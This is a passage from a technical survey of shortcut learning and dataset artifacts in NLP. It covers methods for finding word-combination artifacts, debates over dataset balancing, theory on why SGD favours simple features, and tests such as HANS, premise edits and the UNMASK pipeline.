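| 100% | 14 | 23 |

(The last row uses the exact probability, (1/3)ⁿ, because the formula is inaccurate for such small counts.)

Suppose a dataset is roughly SNLI's size, with 500,000 examples and 20 different words in each. Every example contains 190 word pairs, so the dataset has 95 million pair occurrences. At most about 275,000 pairs could therefore occur at least 345 times each, which is fewer than one in a thousand of the possible pairs. In practice the number will be far lower, because common pairs such as "a" and "is" occur many more than 345 times. Two words that each appear in 1% of the examples will appear together only about 50 times if they are independent. That is enough to detect a pair whose examples always have the same label, but not one whose examples have that label half the time.

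The code words would be easy to find this way, because each pair would occur in a ninth of the examples. A habit that people express in many words is much harder to detect. If "camera", "photo" and "lens" all go with "crying", "sobbing" and "weeping", the evidence is spread over nine pairs, and each may be too rare to pass.

A test for word pairs also has to account for each word's own effect. "Nobody" is associated with the contradiction label in SNLI, so "nobody" together with "the" will be too, and comparing each pair with the chance rate of 1/3 would flag thousands of such pairs. To find interactions, the test has to compare the share of a pair's examples that have a given label with the share expected if the two words' effects added up. The result depends on the scale on which the effects are added, as it does for a model's output.

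### Narrowing the search

A practical search therefore starts from a smaller set of combinations that there is reason to suspect. One way to choose them is to give a baseline an extra noun, as Feng and colleagues did. This tests a whole family of combinations at once without listing them, although the baseline's accuracy doesn't show which ones mattered.

Gardner and colleagues used syntax to choose pairs for a different task, deciding whether a prepositional phrase attaches to a verb or a noun. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" attaches to the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" attaches to the noun. They therefore tested only pairs of a verb and a preposition, and many came close to the threshold or passed it. Some of those pairs reflect facts about English, such as that "of" almost never attaches to "have", so a person has to judge which pairs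 are artifacts, as with the list of single words.

The method in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) chooses the combinations automatically. It first learns a grammar from the dataset's sentences, without using the labels. The grammar is a set of rules for building sentences out of abstract symbols and words. Each rule has a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities to make the dataset's sentences as likely as possible.

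For a task with two sentences, the grammar builds both at once. Each leaf of the tree pairs a word from the first sentence with its counterpart in the second. Ideally, the leaves for "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" would be a/a, man/woman, is/is and walking/walking. If a word has no counterpart, the grammar pairs it with an empty slot, written ε, so adding "sad" to the second sentence gives the leaf ε/sad.

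Friedman and colleagues then find the most likely tree for every example and treat each complete branch, down to its words, as a candidate feature. The number of candidates is roughly the number of words in the training data, which is far smaller than the number of possible combinations. They rank the candidates by *mutual information* with the label:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) · log [ p(y, z) / (p(y) · p(z)) ]

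Here Z is 1 if the branch occurs in the tree and 0 if it doesn't, Y is the label, and the sum runs over all combinations of their values. This is an average of the PMI scores from the previous section, weighted by how often each combination occurs, so a branch ranks highly only if it is both skewed toward a label and reasonably common.

The last step groups high-ranking branches that have the same symbol at the top and favour the same label, which helps with the rarity problem. "Man/woman", "boy/girl" and "dog/cat" all come under one symbol. Together they occur in 1,235 of the 65,000 SNLI training examples that Friedman and colleagues used, and 91.1% of those 1,235 are contradictions.

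On the IMDB reviews, a single symbol covered the ratings, including forms that earlier work hadn't documented, such as "my grade : d" and "1 / 2 from * * * *". All 41 training reviews with phrases such as "3 out of 10", "4 out of 10" or "1 out of 10" were negative. The method also found less obvious patterns. Negative reviews were about three times as likely as positive ones to mention the film's length, and 95.5% of the reviews that named Steven Seagal, Uwe Boll or a few others were negative.

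To see how much the alignment matters, Friedman and colleagues compared each SNLI feature with two simpler ones. One requires only that the two words occur somewhere in the premise and the hypothesis, and the other requires only the hypothesis word. The percentages below, worked out from their counts, show how often the feature comes with its most common label:

| Pattern | Aligned pair | Two words anywhere | Hypothesis word only |
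|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite subject (man/woman) | 91% | 66% | 36% |
| Opposite verb (standing/sitting) | 93% | 84% | 46% |
| Opposite adjective (black/white) | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Same verb (walking/walking) | 68% | 51% | 39% |

The hypothesis word in the first row predicts the label barely better than chance (33%), but the aligned pair almost determines it. So SNLI contains strong combinations that counting single words would largely miss. Alignment added almost nothing on QQP, a dataset of question pairs labelled as paraphrases or not. Among pairs of questions about the same popular topic, 83% of those with the aligned feature were paraphrases, compared with 82% of those with the plain word pair.

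Whether these combinations are artifacts is less clear. If the premise is about a man and the hypothesis says the same of a woman, "contradiction" is usually right because of what the words mean. The problem is when a model applies the rule where it doesn't hold. Friedman and colleagues tested this by moving adjectives to another noun. The hypothesis "a black dog running down a path" contradicts the premise "a white dog running down a path", but is neutral given "a dog running down a white path". BERT got all 40 control examples right but answered 9 of the 10 test examples wrong, each time with "contradiction". Its rule therefore seems to have been cruder than the pattern in the grammar, since it responded to opposite colours regardless of what they described.

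Ten examples are very few, but a larger set of 281 automatic tests supported the same conclusion, with an error rate of 71%. Each test could contain several edited versions, and a single wrong answer made the whole test count as an error.

The method is impractical for long sentences because the computation needed to parse a pair grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies it by 64. Friedman and colleagues had to leave out about 20% of SNLI and 30% of QQP for this reason, and the rest still took 12 to 24 hours on four GPUs. The method also uses one tree for both sentences, which assumes that they have a similar structure. "Camera" and "crying" play different roles in their sentences, so the grammar would probably not pair them, and their connection would be hard to find among larger branches that differ from example to example. Mutual information also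 doesn't separate interactions from the effects of single words. One of the highest-ranking SNLI features was an added function word such as "to" or "for", a skew that the single-word test already finds. A language model can also suggest candidates, as in *UNMASK*.

### Balancing combinations

If a search does turn up a suspicious pair, the natural remedy is to add or remove examples until the pair no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing too little leaves spurious correlations in the data, while balancing too much removes what the model should learn. They start with a training set of four phrases:

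| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

As in Eisenstein's pizza sentences, no single word predicts the label. A model can still get all four examples right by memorising the pairs, without learning what "not" does. It may then misread "not very good" as praise because it contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" on its own. Removing this shortcut would require balancing pairs as well, but triples could then provide the same kind of shortcut.

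But balancing has to stop short of covering every combination of words, or nothing in the dataset will predict the label. Suppose the longest text has n words, and someone balances every combination of up to n words. The longest texts must then appear equally often with each label. Once they do, the texts one word shorter must too, and so on down to texts of a single word.

In the code-word dataset, balancing the pairs would be right, since they are a pure artifact. But balancing "very good" and "not good" would remove the evidence for what these phrases mean. The statistics look the same in both cases, so they can't show which pairs to balance.

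Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the danger with XOR, a function of two bits that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. They add a copy of each input with a star in front and the opposite label. This balances all the pairs, and they conclude that it would prevent models from learning the function. But a model could still learn it by flipping its answer whenever there is a star. The signal has moved from pairs to triples, and only balancing those too would remove it. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the spurious correlations while keeping enough to learn from.

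Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a dataset is desirable. Texts leave out most of their context, and readers fill it in with defaults. Asked in 2022 who the US president was, a person would have said Joe Biden, although the answer would have been different if the question were about 2019 or a television series. A model that had learned no such defaults would be worse at understanding language. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think it is right to stop models from learning as defaults.

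One reply to this argument is that Gardner and colleagues did not ask for so much, since they want the interactions between features to remain informative about the label. Partial balancing also seems to help. Earlier researchers had classified a subset of SNLI examples as ambiguous and found that models trained on it generalised better than models trained on the full training set. Gardner and colleagues found that this subset had far fewer skewed words than a random sample of the same size. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, so the disagreement is mainly about how much balancing to do.

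Eisenstein suggests concentrating on a narrower set of features, those that one could change without changing the correct label, like "pizza" in his example. The same rule works for combinations. Balancing pairs of code words is safe because replacing one pair with another doesn't change the correct label, but replacing "not good" with "very good" does.

Joshi and colleagues explain why balancing can help even with words that a model has to read. A word such as "not" appears in some constructions that are both rare and difficult, such as double negation, and balancing gives these more weight in training. But balancing doesn't make a model equally good on all kinds of examples. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on NLI examples in which the hypothesis shared most of its words with the premise, with the three labels equally common so that overlap didn't predict the label. The model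 still did poorly on examples with little overlap, especially entailments. The two groups need different knowledge. With high overlap, it may be enough to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while with low overlap the model may have to know that northern Canada is cold.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also point to datasets whose builders had filtered out examples that were easy for existing models. On one of them, SWAG, the best accuracy was 59% at release, and BERT soon reached 86%. They see this as an arms race in which larger models find ever subtler correlations. The scores alone don't prove this, since the larger models may also have become better at the task. The HellaSwag result from the previous section is more direct evidence, because a trained model given only the answer choices did better after the filtering than before.

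Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend training on more text with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and letting models decline to answer when the input is ambiguous, rather than balancing datasets further. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or a complaint. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence.

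They also suggest relying less on large training sets, since a model that gets only a few examples has little chance to learn a dataset's quirks. This fits a later finding by Chandak and colleagues that Qwen3-4B made far less use of the MMLU-Pro answer choices when they only prompted it than when they trained it. But prompting doesn't remove correlations that a model learned from its pretraining text, and checking the labelled dataset won't reveal those.

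## When training favours a single-word rule and when a combination

A model may ignore a combination of features that perfectly predicts the label in its training data. Several rules usually fit the same examples about equally well, and training favours some over others. Suppose Eisenstein's four pizza sentences appear in equal numbers, and writers end 90% of the positive ones and 10% of the negative ones with an exclamation mark. A model could label every sentence correctly by combining the verb with the adjective, or 90% of them by using only the punctuation.

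As with the stars and moons, only examples on which the rules disagree can show which one a model learned. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses such examples in its tests. A shortcut always agrees with the answer in training but not in testing, so test accuracy and the share of answers that follow the shortcut show which rule the model uses. One shortcut is whether the final answer is at an odd or even position in the written working.

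### A single feature against a combination

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out mathematically what a small neural network does in a situation much like the pizza example. The network's input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The first two determine the label:

| Sentence | x₁ (verb) | x₂ (adjective) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
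| was delicious | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| was disappointing | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| wasn't delicious | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| wasn't disappointing | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The label is −x₁x₂, which is XOR written with +1 and −1. The third input, x₃, corresponds to the exclamation mark and equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, so a smaller λ means a stronger correlation. The other inputs are random noise. LaBonte and Muthukumar call the combination of x₁ and x₂ the signal and x₃ the spurious feature, but the mathematics is the same whichever rule people intended the network to learn.

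The network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a fresh batch of examples at each step and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The main theorem assumes small random starting weights, large batches, and exceptions that become rarer than 1/log d as d grows.

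Under these assumptions, the trained network gets almost every example right when x₃ agrees with the label and almost every example wrong when it doesn't. Yet the network could have learned XOR from about the same number of examples if x₃ had been random.

In the first of three training stages, the network's outputs are close to zero, so all examples influence the weights about equally. Raising the weight on x₃ in a neuron with a positive output weight helps on most examples and hurts only on the exceptions. Very soon, the weight on x₃ has the same sign as the output weight in every neuron.

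In the second stage, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. If w is its size, s is the size of the part of the neuron's weights that matches the XOR pattern, η is the step size and θ is the scale of the starting weights, then up to constant factors

change in w per step ≈ η(w + θ)

change in s per step ≤ η(s + θ(log d)^C/√d)

where C is a constant. Both quantities can grow at a similar rate, but the second has a much smaller head start. Ignoring the logarithm, the difference is a factor of 100 for 10,000 inputs. The reason is that changing the weight on x₁ alone helps on half of the examples and hurts on the other half. It is useful only if the neuron already weights x₁ and x₂ in the right pattern, and random starting weights contain very little of that pattern. By the end of this stage, the network's answer is simply x₃ on nearly all examples.

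The third stage takes up most of the training, and during it x₃ slows learning of the combination. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is its margin, which is positive if the network is right and larger if it is more confident. The margins are about equal in size, but positive for the examples that x₃ predicts correctly and negative for the exceptions. With 1% exceptions and margins of ±3, the first group has a combined influence of 0.99 × 0.047 = 0.047, and the exceptions add 0.01 × 0.953 = 0.010. The total was 0.5 at the start of training, so it has fallen by almost nine tenths. Most of the examples that could teach the network XOR now have little effect on the weights, because the network already classifies them correctly using x₃.

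A second effect arises because a weighted sum can't compute XOR, so the network depends on the point at which each neuron switches from zero to a positive output. Once a neuron's weight on x₃ is large, x₃ almost always determines whether that neuron is on, so x₁ and x₂, with their small weights, rarely affect it.

The outcome can be different if the share of exceptions stays fixed as d grows. The weight on x₃ then stops growing when the errors on the exceptions balance the gains on the other examples, which gives the network time to learn the combination. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept using the x₃ shortcut.

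For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive how long the combination needs to overtake x₃:

time = log(√g / s₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)g), with g = log((1 − λ)/λ)

Here s₀ is the initial size of the XOR part. If s₀ is 0.001, catching up takes 4.6 times as long when the exceptions fall from 10% to 1%, and 31 times as long when they fall to 0.1%. This is only a rough guide, since the analysis of the full network remains open.

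### From a small network to a language model

The proof covers networks with a single layer of neurons, inputs of +1 and −1, and one combination competing with one individual feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that extending it to more layers would be difficult. The proof also assumes new examples at every training step, whereas people usually fine-tune language models on the same examples several times, so the models can memorise exceptions.

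The biggest difference is probably that language models start from pretrained weights, not random ones. They have already learned how "not" affects the adjective after it, so "not good" may be almost as easy to use as a single feature. The BERT model that Friedman and colleagues tested, for example, had learned a rule about pairs of opposite colours. Language models can also learn planted two-token rules almost perfectly. The XOR result therefore explains why training tends to favour a single word over a competing combination, but it can't be used to calculate how many exceptions a language model needs before it learns the combination.

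Pretraining may also offer some direct protection. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that models trained to fill in hidden words are more robust to a single misleading token, because the prediction for a hidden position can't depend on the token that was there. The paper acknowledges that predictions for other positions can still depend on the misleading token, and that people don't normally classify texts from these predictions. It only conjectures that the benefit carries over to ordinary use.

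### Simple features and extractable features

Experiments had shown *simplicity bias*, a preference for simple rules, before the XOR proof. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the best decision boundary needs. One piece is enough if all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values. If the classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

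One of Shah and colleagues' datasets had 50 features, each enough to predict the label perfectly. One feature needed a single cut to separate the classes, and the other 49 needed four. To see which features the trained networks used, the researchers replaced a feature's values with values from randomly chosen other examples. Doing this to the simple feature reduced the AUC, a measure of how well the scores separate the classes, from 1.0 to 0.5, which is chance. Doing it to all 49 others left the AUC at 1.0. Networks trained on pictures that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck likewise used only the digit.

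Shah and colleagues also report that networks relied only on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the others. They built a dataset in which noise limits the simple feature to 95% accuracy while each complex feature allows 100%. Training several networks and combining their outputs did not solve the problem. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later analysed this bias rigorously in networks with one hidden layer, and point out that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets. A feature with five bands also differs from a combination of words, so these experiments support the XOR result only indirectly.

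Whether a model relies on a feature depends on both how well the feature predicts the label and how easily the model can extract and use it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) calls the first *predictivity*, defined as the share of examples in which the feature matches the label, and the second *availability*. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two features were equally predictive, image models typically relied more on the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network.

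Lovering and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which features a pretrained language model will prefer. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) summarises their finding that models tend to generalise from the features that are more *extractable*. To measure extractability, one trains a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the feature from the model's internal representation. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers with the probe's help, so a lower score means the feature is easier to extract.

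*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies this measure to GPT-2 and finds the bias described in its title. In its six sentiment set-ups, the ratio of the spurious feature's score to the target feature's score ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. At the low end, the spurious feature scored 171 bits and the target 907, so one would expect the model to prefer the spurious feature. The method does not require the feature to be a single word, so one could compare "3 out of 10" with "boring" in the same way. *Measuring Inductive Biases* notes that the method is harder to apply when a model learns from examples in its prompt.

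### Rules that depend on many inputs

Combinations also differ in how many parts they have and in how the parts work together. A useful measure is *sensitivity*, the number of single-feature changes that would flip a rule's output on a given input. The parity rule, which is XOR when there are two words, labels an input positive if an odd number of k words are present. Changing any one of the words flips the output, so the sensitivity is k on every input. If the rule instead requires all k words to be present, most single-word changes have no effect on the output. When each word is present half the time, the average sensitivity of this rule is k/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is 0.02 for ten words, compared with 10 for parity.

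Hahn and Rofin (2024) use sensitivity to explain why transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have trouble learning functions such as parity over long inputs. A transformer can represent such a function, but small changes to its weights destroy it, so training is unlikely to reach those weights. *Sometimes less is more* likewise treats a parity over more bits as a less available feature. But this limit does little to prevent transformers from learning most artifacts in text. For example, a rule about one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis has a sensitivity of only two, however long the sentences are.

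### Language models with adjustable shortcuts

In more recent experiments, researchers trained language models on data in which they could control how reliable each rule was. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on two million short calculations such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The answer follows from the middle expression in one operation and from the first expression in two. Wang and colleagues randomly corrupted numbers in both expressions at different rates, then changed the middle expression in a test to see whether the answer changed too.

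Without corruption, both rules always gave the right answer, and the model used the one with a single operation. When 1% of the first expressions and 10% of the middle ones were corrupt, the model started with the simpler rule, at about 90% accuracy, and later switched to the more reliable one, at about 99%. In between, its answers were almost random when the two expressions disagreed. When the rule with more operations was made harder, it took more corruption to make the model switch.

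The model learned the simpler rule first but did not always keep it. The timing of the switch, and sometimes the final rule, varied with the random seed. A five-layer transformer switched sooner than a three-layer one. Both rules combine several numbers, so the experiment compares a short calculation with a longer one, not a single feature with a combination.

Wang and colleagues also tested a single-number shortcut in calculations of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, where each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 38. They say that the answer is very likely to be 0 if c is 0, 2 or 19. The answer is always 0 when c = 0, but when c = 19 it is 0 only if d is even, about half the time. The claim is wrong for c = 2, where the answer is 0 only if d is 0 or 19, about 5% of the time.

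On examples with these values of c, changing d affected the model's output less than on ordinary examples, and the model more often reached the right answer after writing a wrong d. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model used the shortcut. But a model that correctly multiplied d by c would also show these differences to some extent, because d doesn't affect the product when c is 0. This result is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiments with corrupted numbers.

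Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied the strength of a shortcut. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined each attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. A model normally needs the full name to recall a fact about a particular person, so predicting from the surname alone is a single-feature rule that competes with a rule combining the parts of the name.

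They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on half of these people, and taught the models to answer "I don't know" about people they had not seen. As ρ increased, the models recalled fewer facts about people from the training data and refused fewer questions about unknown people. Larger models were not more robust. Methods for detecting made-up answers, such as checking the model's confidence, also got worse, and most worked poorly at ρ = 0.9. This fits the XOR result, in which a good single feature reduces the pressure to learn anything else.

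Dong, Wang and their colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models on real factual questions. The models were more confident in an answer, even a wrong one, when the people and things in it often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the question. This part is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control what these models saw in training, and things that often appear together are often genuinely connected.

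### Predicting which combinations a model will learn

No formula predicts from word counts what a fine-tuned language model will learn, but a practitioner can make a reasonable guess, starting with the number of examples in which the combination and the best single-word rule give different answers. Suppose a suspicious pair of words occurs in 2,000 examples. If a single word predicts the right label in 95% of them, only 100 examples favour the pair over the word. If no single word helps, all 2,000 do. A common combination can therefore matter less than a rarer one for which no single word helps. Removing some of the examples that the single-word rule labels correctly increases the share of exceptions, which LaBonte and Muthukumar expect to slow learning of the single feature.

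A combination usually becomes rarer as it requires more words. If a third, unrelated word occurs in 1% of the examples, adding it to a pair of words makes the combination a hundred times rarer than the pair alone. Fixed phrases such as "out of 10" are an exception because their words nearly always occur together.

It also matters whether the parts of a combination predict the label separately. Suppose the label is positive exactly when two words are both present, and each word independently appears in half the examples. Seeing one word then raises the chance of a positive label from 25% to 50%, and training can start from that partial clue. Under an XOR rule, seeing one word doesn't change the chance, so the rule should take longer to learn unless pretraining has already made the combination easy to extract.

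| Combination | Best competing single word | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A pair of code words in every example | no better than chance | the model learns the pair |
| Opposites such as black/white | a weak clue | the model learns the pair, perhaps too crudely |
| An unfamiliar pair in 2,000 examples | right in 95% of them | the model mostly uses the single word |
| Whether an odd number of 30 words are present | no better than chance | the model probably doesn't learn the rule |

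The third prediction is the least certain, since it depends on how long training lasts. A model that relies on the single word after one pass through the data may have learned the pair after ten, so it makes sense to test the final model and repeat the test with a few random seeds.

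## Testing which parts of the input a trained model uses

To find out whether a trained model uses a pattern, one can edit the input so that the pattern disappears, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes. This only helps if the rules that the model might be using predict different results. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" for the premise "A man is walking" and the hypothesis "A woman is walking". It may be comparing the two subjects, or it may have learned that "woman" in a hypothesis goes with contradiction. Here is what each rule predicts for four versions of the pair:

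| Subject of premise | Subject of hypothesis | Rule: "woman" in hypothesis | Rule: subjects differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | contradiction | contradiction |
| man | man | no contradiction | no contradiction |
| woman | woman | contradiction | no contradiction |
| woman | man | no contradiction | contradiction |

Changing only the premise distinguishes the two rules, whereas both predict that the contradiction disappears when only the hypothesis changes. It is best to test all four combinations of original and changed sentences, because if the model uses the two sentences together, the effect of changing one depends on the other.

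### HANS and lexical overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They call this rule the *lexical overlap heuristic*. It gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for the same hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which differs from the first premise only in word order.

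Overlap is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis. Pairing the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" with a premise about a dog removes the overlap without changing any words in the hypothesis. Counting single words therefore can't detect overlap, and neither can a hypothesis-only baseline.

The overlap rule is right for 89% of the MultiNLI training examples with complete overlap. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 such examples that were entailed and 261 that were not. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with an extra rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

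To test for the rule, McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples from each. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so a model can't succeed by rejecting implausible hypotheses. They also separated the general rule from two narrower ones, which apply when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise (a *subsequence*) or a complete grammatical unit of it (a *constituent*).

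They trained BERT and three older models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, counting "neutral" and "contradiction" both as "not entailed". BERT got 84% right on MultiNLI's own test set. On the HANS examples where the correct answer is "entailment", it got at least 95% right in each group. The table shows its accuracy on the others, along with later results from *UNMASK*, which trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same data with three random seeds:

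| Example where overlap misleads | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2026 | RoBERTa, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 16% | 10% | 81% |
| "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 4% | 1% | 30% |
| "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 16% | 5% | 41% |

Random guessing between the two answers would score 50%. BERT scored far below that because it almost always gave the answer that the overlap rule predicts. Two of the older models scored 3% or less in every group.

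People also find some of these sentences hard. Crowd workers got 76% right, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded those who failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so overlap doesn't seem to have caused their mistakes.

RoBERTa has much the same design as BERT but more pretraining. Since both were trained on the same NLI examples, the labelled data alone don't determine whether a model learns the overlap rule. RoBERTa mostly doesn't follow the rule when the words are in a different order, but it still usually accepts "The actor danced" when it was the doctor who danced. Results also vary between training runs. BERT's 10% in the first row is an average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

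### Changing the premise under a fixed hypothesis

HANS shows that a model can fail badly when a shortcut misleads it, but not that artifacts determine most predictions. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a high hypothesis-only score means that a model given both sentences ignores the premise, as people often infer. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses got 70% of SNLI right, and one that saw both sentences got 91%, so the second model could in principle have got most of its correct answers from the hypothesis alone.

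They selected SNLI test examples that the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model with the full input had labelled correctly, since these probably contained the most artifacts. They then rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "A girl debates eating at a certain restaurant." is neutral given the original premise, in which a girl looks at a restaurant building, but a contradiction given the edited premise, in which she is enjoying her food there.

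Srikanth and Rudinger edited 50 examples for each of the six possible changes of label. One of them wrote the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answer, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.78). RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited examples was as follows:

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
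| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that looked only at the hypothesis would give the same answer before and after the edit, so it would fail on every example it had previously got right. RoBERTa got 73% right on average, so it does use the premise.

RoBERTa got only 42% right when a neutral example became an entailment, and it often kept answering "neutral". The paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70% is therefore wrong for one of the six types of change. The wording of the hypothesis may have biased the model towards "neutral". These examples could also be harder because neutral hypotheses add details that the model has to recognise in the new premise. However, RoBERTa got 90% right on edits from contradiction to entailment, which also had to make the whole hypothesis true. Each type of change was tested on 50 examples, so the 42% has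 a margin of error of about 14 points, and all these figures are the best of five training runs.

The other 300 edited examples come from a related task with three sentences. Given a premise and a neutral hypothesis, the model has to decide whether a third sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. RoBERTa scored 65% when given only the third sentence and 82% when given all three. After Srikanth and Rudinger edited the hypothesis to reverse the answer, RoBERTa got 76% right for edits in one direction and 75% for edits in the other.

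Srikanth and Rudinger also ran the bag-of-words models on the edited examples to check that the edits hadn't introduced easy word cues. The models scored 16% on the SNLI examples and 24.3% on the others, well below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. But they had chosen many of the examples because these models got the originals right. A model that tends to repeat its old answer will score below chance on examples chosen this way, so the low scores are weaker evidence of difficulty than they seem.

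The results make most sense if RoBERTa uses the artifact and the context together. As an invented example, the wording of a hypothesis might add 2 to the log-odds of "neutral", while the comparison with the premise adds or subtracts 3. The total is then 5 on an ordinary neutral example and −1 after the edit, so the prediction flips even though the artifact still has an effect. If the comparison added or subtracted only 1.5, the total after the edit would be +0.5 and the prediction would stay the same. Counting flipped predictions shows only which influence is stronger, so seeing both requires looking at the change in probability.

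### An automatic pipeline from pattern to test

HANS and the edited premises took a lot of manual work, and McCoy and colleagues had to suspect the overlap rule before they could test it. *UNMASK* automates both the search for patterns and the edits. On MultiNLI, it works as follows:

1. From 5,000 training examples, GPT-4o proposes surface patterns and writes each as a true-or-false Python expression, such as whether the two sentences share more than two words.
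2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each expression matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 proposals remain.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns that go with a label, with a correction for the number of tests, and repeats the test on held-out examples. The ten best patterns go on to the next step.
4. The pipeline checks whether the model gives a pattern's label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. All ten passed.
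5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python expression confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the intended answer.
6. The pipeline compares the model's probability for the pattern's label before and after the edit. The model counts as using the pattern if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant.

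Some of the results are below. The *odds ratio* is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
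| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | no | no |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The pipeline rediscovered lexical overlap and negation without anyone specifying them in advance. Training that reduced the influence of the patterns raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy from 52% to 65% and RoBERTa's from 74% to 79%, which is further evidence that at least some of the patterns matter.

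*UNMASK* takes the last row as a sign that a strong pattern in the data need not affect the model. But the average drop of 7.4 points is about as large as the drops for patterns that passed the test. This pattern differs in having only 27 edited examples, compared with at least 47 for every other pattern. By the paper's estimate, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result doesn't show whether BERT uses the pattern.

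The edits are also imperfect. One changes a hypothesis that Nepal's temples can't be pagodas "because no one knows this construction style" to one that they "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style is "unknown". The Python expression counts the negation as removed because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT responds to negation in general, this edit leaves much of the cue in place and understates the cue's effect.

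Other edits may overstate it. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found five that had weakened the original relation, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". The paper calls these borderline. If a tenth of the edits did change the correct label, even a perfect model would lower its probability by up to 10 points on average, which is as large as many of the reported effects. Removing shared words can also make an entailment harder to recognise, because the model then has to match different words that mean the same thing. The pipeline also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so it attributes their combined effect to one pattern.

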